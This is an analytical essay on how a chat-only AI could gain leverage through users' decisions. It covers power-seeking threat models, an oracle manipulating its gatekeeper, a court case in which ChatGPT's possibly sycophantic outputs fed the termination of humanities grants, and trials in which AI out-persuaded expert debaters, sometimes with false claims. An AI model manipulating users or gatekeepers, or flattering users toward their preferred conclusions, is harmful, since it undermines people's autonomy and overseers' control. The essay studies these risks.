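# Conversational influence over users as a source of power for AI systems without tools or permissions

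## Why an AI that only talks might still hold power

Conversational influence is the effect an AI system has on the world through the people who talk to it. They read its answers, change their minds or settle on a plan, and then act. Much of the writing on AI safety concerns systems that act directly, by sending emails, moving money or running code. A chat-only system can do none of these things, because it has no tools, credentials or accounts and can only produce text for a person to read. Researchers disagree about how much harm such a system could do, and the usual argument about AI catastrophe does not settle the question.

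### Goals and leverage

That argument starts from misalignment, which means that an AI system's goals differ from what its makers intended. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and less interference, so a system that plans well has a reason to seek them whatever its final goal is. This idea is called instrumental convergence. If a very capable system seeks these things and succeeds, people can no longer correct it.

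The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets out the conditions a system must meet before it would seek power in this way. Its behaviour has to come from planning, and it has to understand its situation well enough to notice a path to power and stick with a plan long enough to carry it out. It has to care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a horizon long enough for power to be useful. Seizing power also has to look better to it than the best alternative, which depends on how much it could gain, what steps it would have to take, how likely it is to succeed and how bad failure would be. Even a system with terrible goals would have no such option worth taking if power were out of its reach.

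Catastrophe seems to require both consistent goals and leverage, and people usually judge an AI system's leverage by its tools. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, do this in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which they wrote for policymakers. They largely set aside what a system is able or inclined to do, because researchers disagree about which abilities matter and at what level. They focus instead on where the system runs and for what purpose (its deployment context), what means it has of affecting the world (its affordances), and what it may do with them (its permissions). Their examples of affordances include internet access, running code, sending email and opening cloud accounts. Their recommendations mention manipulation as a way a future system might get a poorly informed user to grant it more access. The recommendations are less useful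 when a user grants no access but follows the system's advice herself, using her own bank login.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, define an affordance more broadly than their examples suggest. Their definition covers any opportunity to affect the world, which includes a person who listens. They accept that an AI system inside a sealed computer environment still has some affordances, because it interacts with its operators. Their example of a complete lack of affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. The comparison only works for a patient who cannot signal at all, since one who can blink yes and no to a nurse can get a window opened.

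Kenton, Everitt and colleagues at DeepMind took up the question in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021). They distinguished "language agents", which can only produce text, from "delegate agents", which act on a person's behalf. They thought safety research had mostly assumed delegate agents, perhaps because people believed that a system confined to language could do little serious harm. They disputed that belief, but they also called language agents "arguably safer", since a system that can only write has a harder time taking control of its environment. The two judgements are compatible, but neither came with a measurement, and a person deciding whether to approve a particular deployment needs to know how much safer a language agent is.

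### The terms

A retired teacher asks a chatbot how to invest an inheritance, then calls her bank. The chatbot is a chat-only deployment, so she carries out every step that changes anything. If it had her login and placed the investment order itself, that would be direct action, which is a change an AI system makes in the world through tools or permissions, without a person carrying out the step.

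Leverage is how much a system's outputs can affect resources and decisions, by any route. A family solicitor has plenty of leverage over a house she doesn't own, because her clients sign where she tells them to.

A high-stakes context is a deployment in which the system's actions, individually or in total, could contribute to very large or irreversible harm. An assistant works in such a context when it advises the control desk of a city's waterworks, but not when it suggests dinners to a single household. Stix and colleagues compare two military uses of AI, transcribing archive documents and selecting targets, and count only target selection as high-stakes. In a chat-only deployment, the stakes depend largely on the reader's position, since the model and the wording may be identical for a schoolboy and a minister.

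Goal coherence means pursuing the same end across different situations while adapting the means to each. A car salesman with a monthly target does this when he talks about crash tests to young parents and fuel costs to a commuter, aiming to sell a car to each. A kitchen scale that reads ten grams heavy also errs in the same direction every time, but it has no goal. A language model's answers can lean in one direction in the same way, through some accident of its training data. A lean that appears in many conversations is a shared bias whether or not a goal lies behind it.

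Evidence that a model influences users is therefore not yet evidence that it has a goal. In an earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith points out that a model that can plan may still write a given text without planning it, that is, without predicting the text's effects and preferring them to other outcomes. In many experiments on AI persuasion, experimenters tell the model which view to argue for, so the results measure its ability to pursue a goal they chose.

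If an AI that could only talk had a goal of its own, it would find it harder than a long-running agent to meet Carlsmith's requirement that a plan survive long enough to be carried out, because many conversations start with no record of previous ones. The plan would have to fit inside one conversation, be carried forward by some form of memory, or rely on every copy of the model arriving at the same goal afresh. The last possibility is worth taking seriously, since Bengio and colleagues note that instances of the same AI system are likely to share their goals by construction, which makes collusion between them a natural worry. Gaining power through talk is also slow. The time horizon a system needs depends on how fast it can gain power and use it, so a plan that works through people's decisions over months requires a longer time horizon than one that works through a stolen password.

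### Persuasion and manipulation

Many people worry that chatbots will trick users, but honest advice can also influence what users believe and do. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) uses "persuasion" for any influence on a belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist. An AI output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to shape, reinforce or change someone's behaviour, beliefs or preferences by giving relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to have the same effect by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's own decision-making. Manipulation includes deception, but also playing on someone's guilt, which doesn't require a false statement.

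Both definitions depend on the likely effect of the words and how they produce it, so a reviewer can apply them to a transcript without first deciding whether the model has intentions or goals.

The line between rational persuasion and manipulation is hard to hold in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues concede. A fitness coach may cite the evidence on exercise and shame the client about his body in the same session. Even a clear line would not show which conversations give an AI leverage, because leverage depends on what happens to resources and decisions afterwards. A pension trustee persuaded by a chatbot's accurate figures can move just as much money as one persuaded by its flattery. Good reasons also don't guarantee a good result. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone is persuaded by sound reasons to feed a child a nutritious meal, and the child falls ill from an allergy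 that the person had no way of knowing about.

The distinction between manipulation and rational persuasion still matters for other purposes. Many ethicists think manipulation is wrong whatever its consequences, because it fails to respect a person's autonomy, but they generally consider rational persuasion permissible. The distinction may also affect how long the influence lasts, because someone who changed course for a reason can change back if the reason no longer holds. However, a reviewer who searches transcripts for lies and emotional pressure may find nothing wrong with an assistant that offers only true and relevant considerations but favours those on one side.

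El-Sayed and colleagues worry in particular about three features of generative AI. A chatbot can adjust its approach to each of the user's replies. It can work in small steps over a long exchange, some of them too small to notice. And there are far too many conversations for humans to review. They are writing about harmful persuasion, but all three features would help an honest adviser equally well.

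### The oracle proposal

Before today's chatbots existed, people hoped that an AI system might be safe if it could only answer questions. Such a system is called an oracle. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined oracles as a response to the fear that a superintelligent system, one well beyond human ability, would have great power to steer the future towards goals that might be flawed. Ensuring that a system had the right goals had proved harder than expected. Restricting it to answering questions promised some safety in the meantime, because its answers could affect the world only through a person.

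The oracle that Armstrong and his colleagues had in mind was much more guarded than a commercial chatbot. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the oracle runs on a single, physically confined machine, its operators can reset it, it draws background information from a read-only store, and it is at least as intelligent as a human. Armstrong and his colleagues concluded that an oracle may be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still dangerous. They recommended sensible physical controls and called for more research on the system's motivations.

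A sufficiently intelligent oracle, an AI that only answers questions, might manipulate its gatekeeper into giving it other ways to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky explored this possibility in his AI-box experiment, a role-play between a confined "AI" and its human guard. In that scenario, the AI causes harm by acting directly after the guard releases it. But a confined AI can also cause harm if the person reading its answers does what they recommend, and physical security can't prevent that.

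More recent work on question-answering systems shows how this could happen without any scheming by the system. Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, which would estimate how probable various answers are and pursue no goal. They recognise that a user could still turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what to do to reach some end, doing it, and reporting what he observes. The user would supply the goal and carry out the steps the system planned. They regard this as misuse, which technical guardrails, security and law would have to prevent.

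An AI that only talks can also influence events through self-fulfilling predictions. A forecast of an election result can change how people vote, even if it comes from a system with no interest in who wins. One proposed remedy is to have the system make its predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or does not affect anything else. A further check would withhold an answer if giving it would influence the world in ways that breach ethical guidelines. This is a plan for a future system, and ordinary chatbots do not work that way. But the problem is general, because any answer that enough people believe can change what happens, even if the system that gave it has no goal.

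Today's chatbots lack much of what made the oracle attractive. They hold open-ended conversations, while the oracle would only have answered questions, and anyone who opens the app becomes the gatekeeper. However, the 2012 argument assumed an AI at least as intelligent as a human. A weaker system is less likely to outwit an alert reader, but it doesn't have to outwit someone who has come for advice in order to influence them.

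### Stakes per action and stakes in total

A single chat answer rarely causes a catastrophe, because most answers go to people making small decisions, who can ignore the answer or ask someone else. This is the strongest reason to worry less about chat-only deployments, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the best account of when such reasoning works.

In his essay *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than its developers need to gather new data and retrain it. If the system starts to go wrong, they notice and retrain it, losing little in the meantime. A situation is low-stakes only if AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from humans.

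He also gives the idea a mathematical form. The system makes T decisions in a row. Let ρ be the largest difference that any one decision can make to the value of the outcome, on the assumption that the system behaves well ever after. Let k be the delay, counted in decisions, before training can catch up with what has happened. The aim is to keep the total shortfall, compared with a system that had been aligned all along, within a constant multiple of

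ρ × k × √T

The bound on the shortfall grows with the square root of the number of decisions. Four times as many decisions only double it, so the average loss per decision falls the longer the system runs. Christiano says the standard proof of such a bound covers only convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck at a poor solution. He offers informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

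For a chatbot the important quantity is ρk, which he describes as the total damage that AI systems can do before retraining. This can be large even when ρ is small. Suppose a service gives a million answers a day, each answer can cost someone at most £1, and the developer needs thirty days to notice and correct a fault. Then ρ is £1, k is 30 million, and the fault could do up to £30 million of damage before it is corrected. That would not be a catastrophe, but it is far more than £1, and it grows with the number of users and the time the fault goes unnoticed.

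Bad advice may go unnoticed for a long time. Retraining needs a signal that the advice was bad, and Christiano grants that nobody can compute the true value of every decision, because the relevant feedback may take years to arrive. Advice about a pension or a career has this problem. The user's immediate reaction is available sooner, but it measures whether the answer pleased her. If months of conversation have shifted what users approve of, a developer who trains the system on their approval will reinforce the bad advice instead of correcting it.

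Christiano argues that AI could cause enormous trouble even when each decision has low stakes, if humans cannot understand what it is doing. He imagines a society with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, and says the situation there could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". A later commenter on the essay was more optimistic, judging that existing techniques are enough to declare victory on the low-stakes problem. The comment describes no test on advice whose results take years to appear, which is the case that matters most for chat.

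Stix and colleagues define a high-stakes context more narrowly. They expect a malfunction there to have severe effects, and they look for features, such as complexity and little time to respond, that let failures spread rapidly. A public chatbot fits this definition poorly, because its effects pass through people who take their time. Yet the same researchers warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which nobody can say at what moment control was lost. A definition must include total harm to cover such cases, which makes it harder to apply, because total harm cannot be judged from one answer or a list of tools.

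A person judging a chat-only deployment therefore has to find out several things about the people at the other end of the conversation as well as about the model:

- Who acts on the advice, and what do they control?
- How far does a conversation move them from what they would have done anyway?
- Does the advice lean the same way across many conversations? Scattered errors partly cancel and a lean does not, and if there is a lean, it remains to ask whether anything like a goal explains it.
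- Does reliance grow? Reliance is the share of a person's decisions that follow the system's advice without independent checking, and a formal model can trace how a run of good answers raises it.
- What do the effects add up to, over all the users together or through one who has a great deal of power?
- What would direct action add? If tools would make the same system far more dangerous, withholding them buys real safety. If its users already do most of what it recommends, withholding them buys less.

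## Finding out who acts on the advice and what they control

In its *DevDay 2026 Recap* of September 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week. That figure counts everyone who could take the chatbot's advice equally, regardless of what they could do with it. Most of them decide how to spend a household's money and how to do their own jobs, but a few award public grants, draft regulations or maintain software that thousands of others depend on.

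### Listing users by what they can move

Suppose a county council gives a chat-only assistant to 400 people. A reviewer can begin by listing those people and what each of them can change. A reviewer could do the same for a ministry or a bank.

| Users | Number | What one of them can move | Who else must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants officers | 6 | Awards of up to £50,000 | Nobody, though an auditor later samples some awards |
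| Policy officers | 12 | The wording of parking and licensing rules | A committee of councillors |
| Software engineers | 4 | The code that calculates housing benefit | A second engineer |
| Councillors | 50 | One vote each on the budget | A majority of the council |
| Other staff | 328 | Their own working day | Usually nobody |

If each grants officer makes 100 awards a year at the full amount, the six of them hand out £30 million, although they make up only 1.5% of the users. How much of that money the assistant moves depends on what happens between the question and the payment. A rough estimate is

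money moved by advice = V × a × c × s

where V is the value of the decisions, a is the share of them on which the officers ask the assistant, c is the share of those in which the answer changes what the officer does, and s is the share of changed decisions that get past any later check. If a is 0.5, c is 0.1 and s is 0.9, the advice moves £1.35 million a year, for better or worse. Usage figures measure only a. A council that knew nothing else would see £15 million of awards made with the assistant's help, about eleven times the amount that the advice redirected.

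The share c is different from reliance. An officer who follows every answer without checking relies on the assistant completely, but c is zero if the answers match what she would have done anyway.

For most deployments, nobody knows c or s. We know more about them in one American case than in most, because a lawsuit forced the government to hand over its spreadsheets and emails and made the officials involved testify under oath.

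### The humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US federal agency that funds research, museums, archives and teaching. More than 1,400 of its grants ended in the first three days of April 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) reconstructed how this happened in a ruling of 7 May.

On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), as far as the law allowed. Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or "not applicable" for its connection with DEI and related subjects, but they cancelled none. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a unit the president had created to cut spending.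 Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or administered grants before.

Before the first meeting, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "equality", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent the agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, a spreadsheet called "Biden Grants", which listed 1,295 awards with about $322 million still to pay. Cavanaugh suggested the government could claw back that money.

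Fox then used ChatGPT to check grants that the agency's staff had marked "not applicable". He entered each project's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to answer factually in under 120 characters, beginning with yes or no and adding an explanation. He didn't define DEI, and he admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. Neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications or looked at the projects' websites.

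ChatGPT answered yes even when the connection was very slight. It did so for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a scholarly edition of Roman laws, and a plan to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would read war literature.

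Fox pasted the explanations word for word into a column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's own ratings, and sent the lists to McDonald. Nobody told McDonald that a chatbot had written the explanations. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare the projects whose own rationale showed no DEI component, but conceded in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination notices, put McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. Adam Wolfson, who had worked at the NEH for about two decades, could recall only "a couple" of earlier terminations.

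ChatGPT had no access to the agency's grants or its email. It produced short pieces of text, and people carried out every step that stopped a payment. The case therefore shows that a chatbot's text can contribute to changes in public spending.

The sums were modest for a national government, and a court could reverse much of the damage. In 2025 the court suspended the terminations and stopped the government from committing the money elsewhere during the case. After the final ruling, Judge Colleen McMahon permanently blocked the government from enforcing the terminations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* (2026). Some losses are harder to repair. One grantee told the court that she had got her university's approval for leave and passed up other fellowships because she was counting on the award.

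### Who decided

The law gives authority over NEH grants to the agency's chairperson, so the court had to determine who had made the decisions. The government said that McDonald had, with DOGE advising him. But DOGE's staff controlled the lists, overrode McDonald's objections and sent the notices, so the judge found that DOGE had made the decisions. McDonald also could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not, which the judge took as a further sign that he had not made the choice.

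A reviewer using the agency's organisation chart would have listed McDonald as the person who controlled the money, but he neither used the chatbot nor knew about it. Fox's role was officially advisory, but he wrote the prompt and controlled the list. A record of users therefore has to include what each person can make happen in practice, and job titles are a poor guide to that when an organisation is in upheaval.

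The government also argued that if anyone had sorted the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. The judge rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Once officials make an AI system's classifications part of an official act, those classifications are the government's own for constitutional purposes. She held that DOGE had acted without legal authority and had violated the free-speech clause and the guarantee of equal protection.

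In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Jordan Ascher (2026), a lawyer at Governing for Impact, argues that language models are tools and that officials go wrong when they treat one as a source of authority. That view settles who is to blame, but not how much the chatbot influenced what the officials did. A surgeon who follows a colleague's mistaken advice to operate is responsible for the operation, but the advice may still be the reason she operated.

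The evidence on the second question is mixed. Later checks inside the government removed almost nothing, so s was close to one until the court stepped in. Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could name one case in which he had disagreed with a DEI rationale and kept the grant. Cavanaugh also testified that a grant related to DEI could not go on the list of grants to keep. If ChatGPT answered yes for a project that the agency's own staff had cleared, the project could therefore no longer go on that list, which was its only way to keep its grant.

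However, DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". The court counted 1,057 grants that DOGE ended solely because its review had labelled them as DEI, so roughly 400 were ended at least partly for other reasons. The judge found that DOGE had also targeted grants for their association with the previous administration. Ascher writes that DOGE adopted ChatGPT's outputs as the basis for more than 1,400 terminations, but the ruling supports a smaller number. If DOGE would have cancelled nearly everything in any case, c was low, and ChatGPT mainly supplied written reasons for several hundred decisions that somebody already wanted to make.

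The case also doesn't show that ChatGPT had a goal. The judge thought it would not be surprising if the chatbot had inferred from the repeated requests that the two men wanted reasons to cancel grants, and had supplied them. That would be sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. She had no experiment to test this, and a simpler explanation is that the question asked whether a project related to diversity or inclusion "at all", which almost any humanities project does. ChatGPT also answered no to some descriptions, which would be less likely if it were only being sycophantic. Whatever produced the answers, it was Fox and Cavanaugh who aimed to cancel grants, and Fox was already using keyword searches to do so before he asked ChatGPT anything.

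### Rules, speeches and cabinet meetings

Advice can change the outcome more when the user has not already decided the details. US Department of Transportation officials would be in that position under a proposal to have Google's Gemini draft federal transport rules. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) describes the proposal, citing reporting by ProPublica. Officials apparently believed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work. The department's general counsel said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that the rules need only be "good enough". Some staff feared that their job would shrink to proofreading.

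An official who asks a chatbot to draft a rule on pipeline safety may have no opinion about how often an operator should inspect a valve. If the draft sets an interval of eighteen months and the rule is adopted without anyone checking it, the whole industry is legally bound to the chatbot's number. Here c could be large without anyone noticing, because the official had no earlier choice to compare with the draft.

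US law generally requires an agency to publish its proposed rule, consider public comments and justify the final rule, and a court can strike down an arbitrary rule. Ascher argues that an agency that only proofreads a model's draft fails these duties, though he grants that nobody has yet tested this argument in court. He is a critic of the plan and relies on another outlet's reporting. His article is evidence of what officials intended, but it doesn't identify any rule the department has issued this way.

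Heads of government consult chatbots too. Critics said President Lee Jae-myung of South Korea could undermine the independence of two investigative bodies by inviting their officials to a cabinet meeting. *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*, in The Business Times, reports that he replied on social media that he had checked with Gemini, and that this reply caused another outcry.

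Few users control more than a president does, but this exchange is weak evidence that Gemini influenced him. He cited its answer to defend a position against people who were already attacking it. Before he took office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for data research and analysis. People usually do research before they have made up their minds, so a chatbot has a better chance of affecting the decision at that stage. An outsider still couldn't tell which of his decisions ChatGPT changed.

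In response to a freedom of information request made in April 2026, the British government disclosed that neither the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, nor the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025. Tech.eu, which reported the disclosure, notes that both use AI privately and that Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, asked ChatGPT for policy advice. A list of powerful users drawn up under Kyle would therefore have been out of date once Kendall replaced him.

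Ministers who never open a chatbot may still read what one has produced. A government spokesperson told Tech.eu that officials use a range of AI tools in work that ministers direct. One of these, Consult, helped to analyse more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. A minister who reads the resulting summary sees a selection of the public's views that a model helped to make. Members of Parliament have also used ChatGPT to write speeches, often enough for Narayan to urge them to stop. MPs control votes, but an MP may well have decided how to vote before asking for the speech.

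Irish government departments have written rules on using AI. Ministers described the rules in answers to parliamentary questions from Ged Nash, a Labour politician, and The Irish Times collected the answers. The Department of Agriculture does not permit AI for policy documents, speeches, press releases or other official documents. The Department of Health bars generative AI from official work unless there is an approved business case and a risk assessment. The Department of Transport prohibits it for answers to parliamentary questions but lets staff use it for first drafts of some official documents, which they must review, edit and approve.

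Many of these rules govern who writes the document, but AI advice can still influence what it says. The Department of Public Expenditure gives all its staff access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat. They may use AI for initial background research but may not put the text it generates into a memorandum for the government. An official there could ask Copilot for the main arguments on each side of a tax change, find one side more convincing, and write the memorandum in his own words. The memorandum would contain none of the chatbot's sentences but might still reflect its selection of arguments. The Department of Enterprise openly allows AI for "supporting decision making", on condition that staff make their own judgments and remain fully responsible for the result. The ministers' answers also describe official policy, not what civil servants have been measured doing in practice.

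### Telling use from leverage

Usage counts overstate leverage when people want the advice only to justify a decision or when somebody checks it before acting. They can also miss leverage. For example, a log of ChatGPT users would never have included McDonald.

Official records may not show whether anyone used AI. When the NEH case began, the government gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, and none of them showed that anyone had. The spreadsheets and prompts came out only after the judge ordered a wider search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. Most chatbot advice is never examined in a lawsuit, so an organisation that wants to know where the advice is used has to set a disclosure rule beforehand, as Ireland's Department of Children has done for staff who use AI to generate content.

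Disclosure shows that someone asked, but estimating whether the answer mattered requires further records. An organisation can have staff write down their provisional choices before they consult the system, then compare those choices with what they do afterwards. The difference gives a rough value for c, though it will include some changes of mind that would have happened anyway. Drafting work may not involve a provisional choice, so a reviewer can instead pick out the numbers and exceptions in a finished document and ask who chose them and on what evidence.

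The value of s depends on what the checker can see and what she can do about it. Many of the Irish policies mention "human oversight", which may mean anything from rereading the sources to correcting the spelling. In the NEH case, the court found that McDonald had noticed some of the rationales made no sense, even though he had only the short explanations, but he had no real power to stop the terminations. Fox and Cavanaugh had that power, but the judge found no evidence that they had meaningfully reviewed whether the rationales made sense.

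## Measuring how far a conversation moves a person

The humanities case doesn't show how much ChatGPT affected the outcome, because nobody knows which grants Fox and Cavanaugh would have spared without it. Researchers avoid this problem by running trials in which some people talk to an AI about a subject and similar people talk to it about something else, then comparing the two groups.

### How a persuasion trial works

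A participant reads a statement, such as "Britain should build more nuclear power stations", and rates her agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. The experiment randomly assigns her to one of two groups. In the treatment group, the AI has instructions to persuade her to agree with the statement. In the control group, it discusses an unrelated topic, such as whether dogs make better pets than cats. After the conversation, she rates her agreement with the statement again. If final agreement averages 63 in the treatment group and 51 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 12 percentage points.

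Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a difference at the end comes from the conversation or from chance. The control group accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, since people seldom give exactly the same number twice and some may become more agreeable after any pleasant chat.

An average effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that a quarter of people moved by 48 and the rest stayed put, so it shouldn't be read as 12% of people changing their minds. Nor is the average enough to work out how many decisions would change. Suppose a grants officer approves any project she rates above 50. If advice raises her ratings by 12 points, she still rejects a project that goes from 30 to 42 but now approves one that goes from 45 to 57. The share of decisions that advice changes, c in the council example, therefore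 depends on both the size of the effect and how many decisions were already close to the threshold.

### AI against skilled persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four trials held between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three trials used ten statements about British policy. Participants did not know whether their partner was a person or one of several AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers told the models to persuade by giving information. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes.

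| Persuader | Number of people | Effect, in points above the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI, first two trials | – | 13.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the statements, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still beat them by 4.6 to 6.0 points, depending on which trials the analysis pools. No persuader in the first two trials scored above the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

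Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI, studied their old transcripts, which were marked with how far each conversation had moved the other person, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. Their score rose by about one point, which could easily be chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages made more difference. The debaters had written 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. A developer could therefore remove the AI's lead over experts by limiting its messages, but the limited version would still move people by nearly ten points.

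### The number of claims and their accuracy

The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two trials, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After controlling for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between AI and human persuaders.

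The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, accounting for 75% of the variation. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

This evidence is weaker for claims than for speed and length, because the researchers set the AI's speed and length but only counted its claims afterwards. They also can't tell why claims would matter. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener, or a long list may just look like a strong case.

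An earlier and larger project had already pointed to information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 British political issues, with a combined sample of 76,977. They wanted to know what makes a model more persuasive, and compared several candidates:

- **Size.** Ten times as much computing power in a model's initial training went with an extra 1.6 points.
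- **Later training.** Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.
- **Selecting replies.** The researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the listener, generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised a small open model from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o.
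- **Instructions.** Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, against 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.
- **Personal details.** Giving the model information about the participant added 0.4 points on average.

The result for personal details may not hold for a chatbot that has talked with someone for years. In these trials, the model had at most the participant's views, their reasons, and a few facts such as age and political party, with no record of their worries or past decisions.

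The more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. An automated checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, judged 81% of all claims accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conversations that combined the most persuasive conditions, the AI moved people by 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were false.

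However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that states many facts quickly may just get more of them wrong. If so, a developer could correct every error without making the chatbot much less persuasive.

### From opinions to actions

A council or a bank cares more about what people do than about how they answer a rating scale. In their fourth trial, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what individual donations achieve, and 18 human canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Claude raised giving by 21.3 percentage points over the control group, compared with 6.6 for the canvassers.

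Each percentage point is worth one penny, so the AI raised about 21p more per person and the canvassers about 7p more. The canvassers' firm had previously raised about £36.50 per donor for the same charity. Text also suits a language model better than it suits canvassers, who work face to face, so we can't infer from this result who would raise more on a doorstep.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Conversations with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The larger increase is about one extra signature for every five conversations.

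The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were different from those that produced the most signatures. The researchers compared 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study and eight sets of instructions in the second, and found no significant correlation between the two effects in either study. Instructions to supply information about the issue were among the best for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, an evaluation that measures only opinions could easily misjudge how much a chatbot affects behaviour.

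The two effects also occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. A chatbot may therefore have its largest effect on someone who is already inclined to act. For example, an official who already wants to cut a programme may need only a clear plan and some encouragement, and a trial that measured her opinion of the programme would show almost no effect.

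### What remains after months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in all four trials again. Just over two-thirds of those in the first three trials, 2,782 people, rated the same policy statements five to ten months after their conversations. The AI had moved this group by 12.9 points on the day of the conversation, but the effect was now 1.9 points (likely range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

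Participants in the donation trial received another £1 about four and a half months after the first. Neither the AI's appeal nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on how much they gave this time. The AI's group gave an estimated 1.4p more than the canvassers' group, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.2p less to 5p more. A small effect may have lasted, but any remaining difference was much smaller than the original gap.

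Using the immediate result to predict opinions the following year would therefore overstate the effect of one conversation about sevenfold. The remaining 1.9 points are hard to explain as participants giving the answer they think the researchers want, because they have little reason to keep that up for months.

In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. If an effect shrank to about 40% of its size every month, only 1% would be left after five months. In the later follow-up, about 14% was left, after a longer wait for most people. The comparison is rough because the models and issues differed, but it suggests that most of the effect fades early and a small part lasts much longer.

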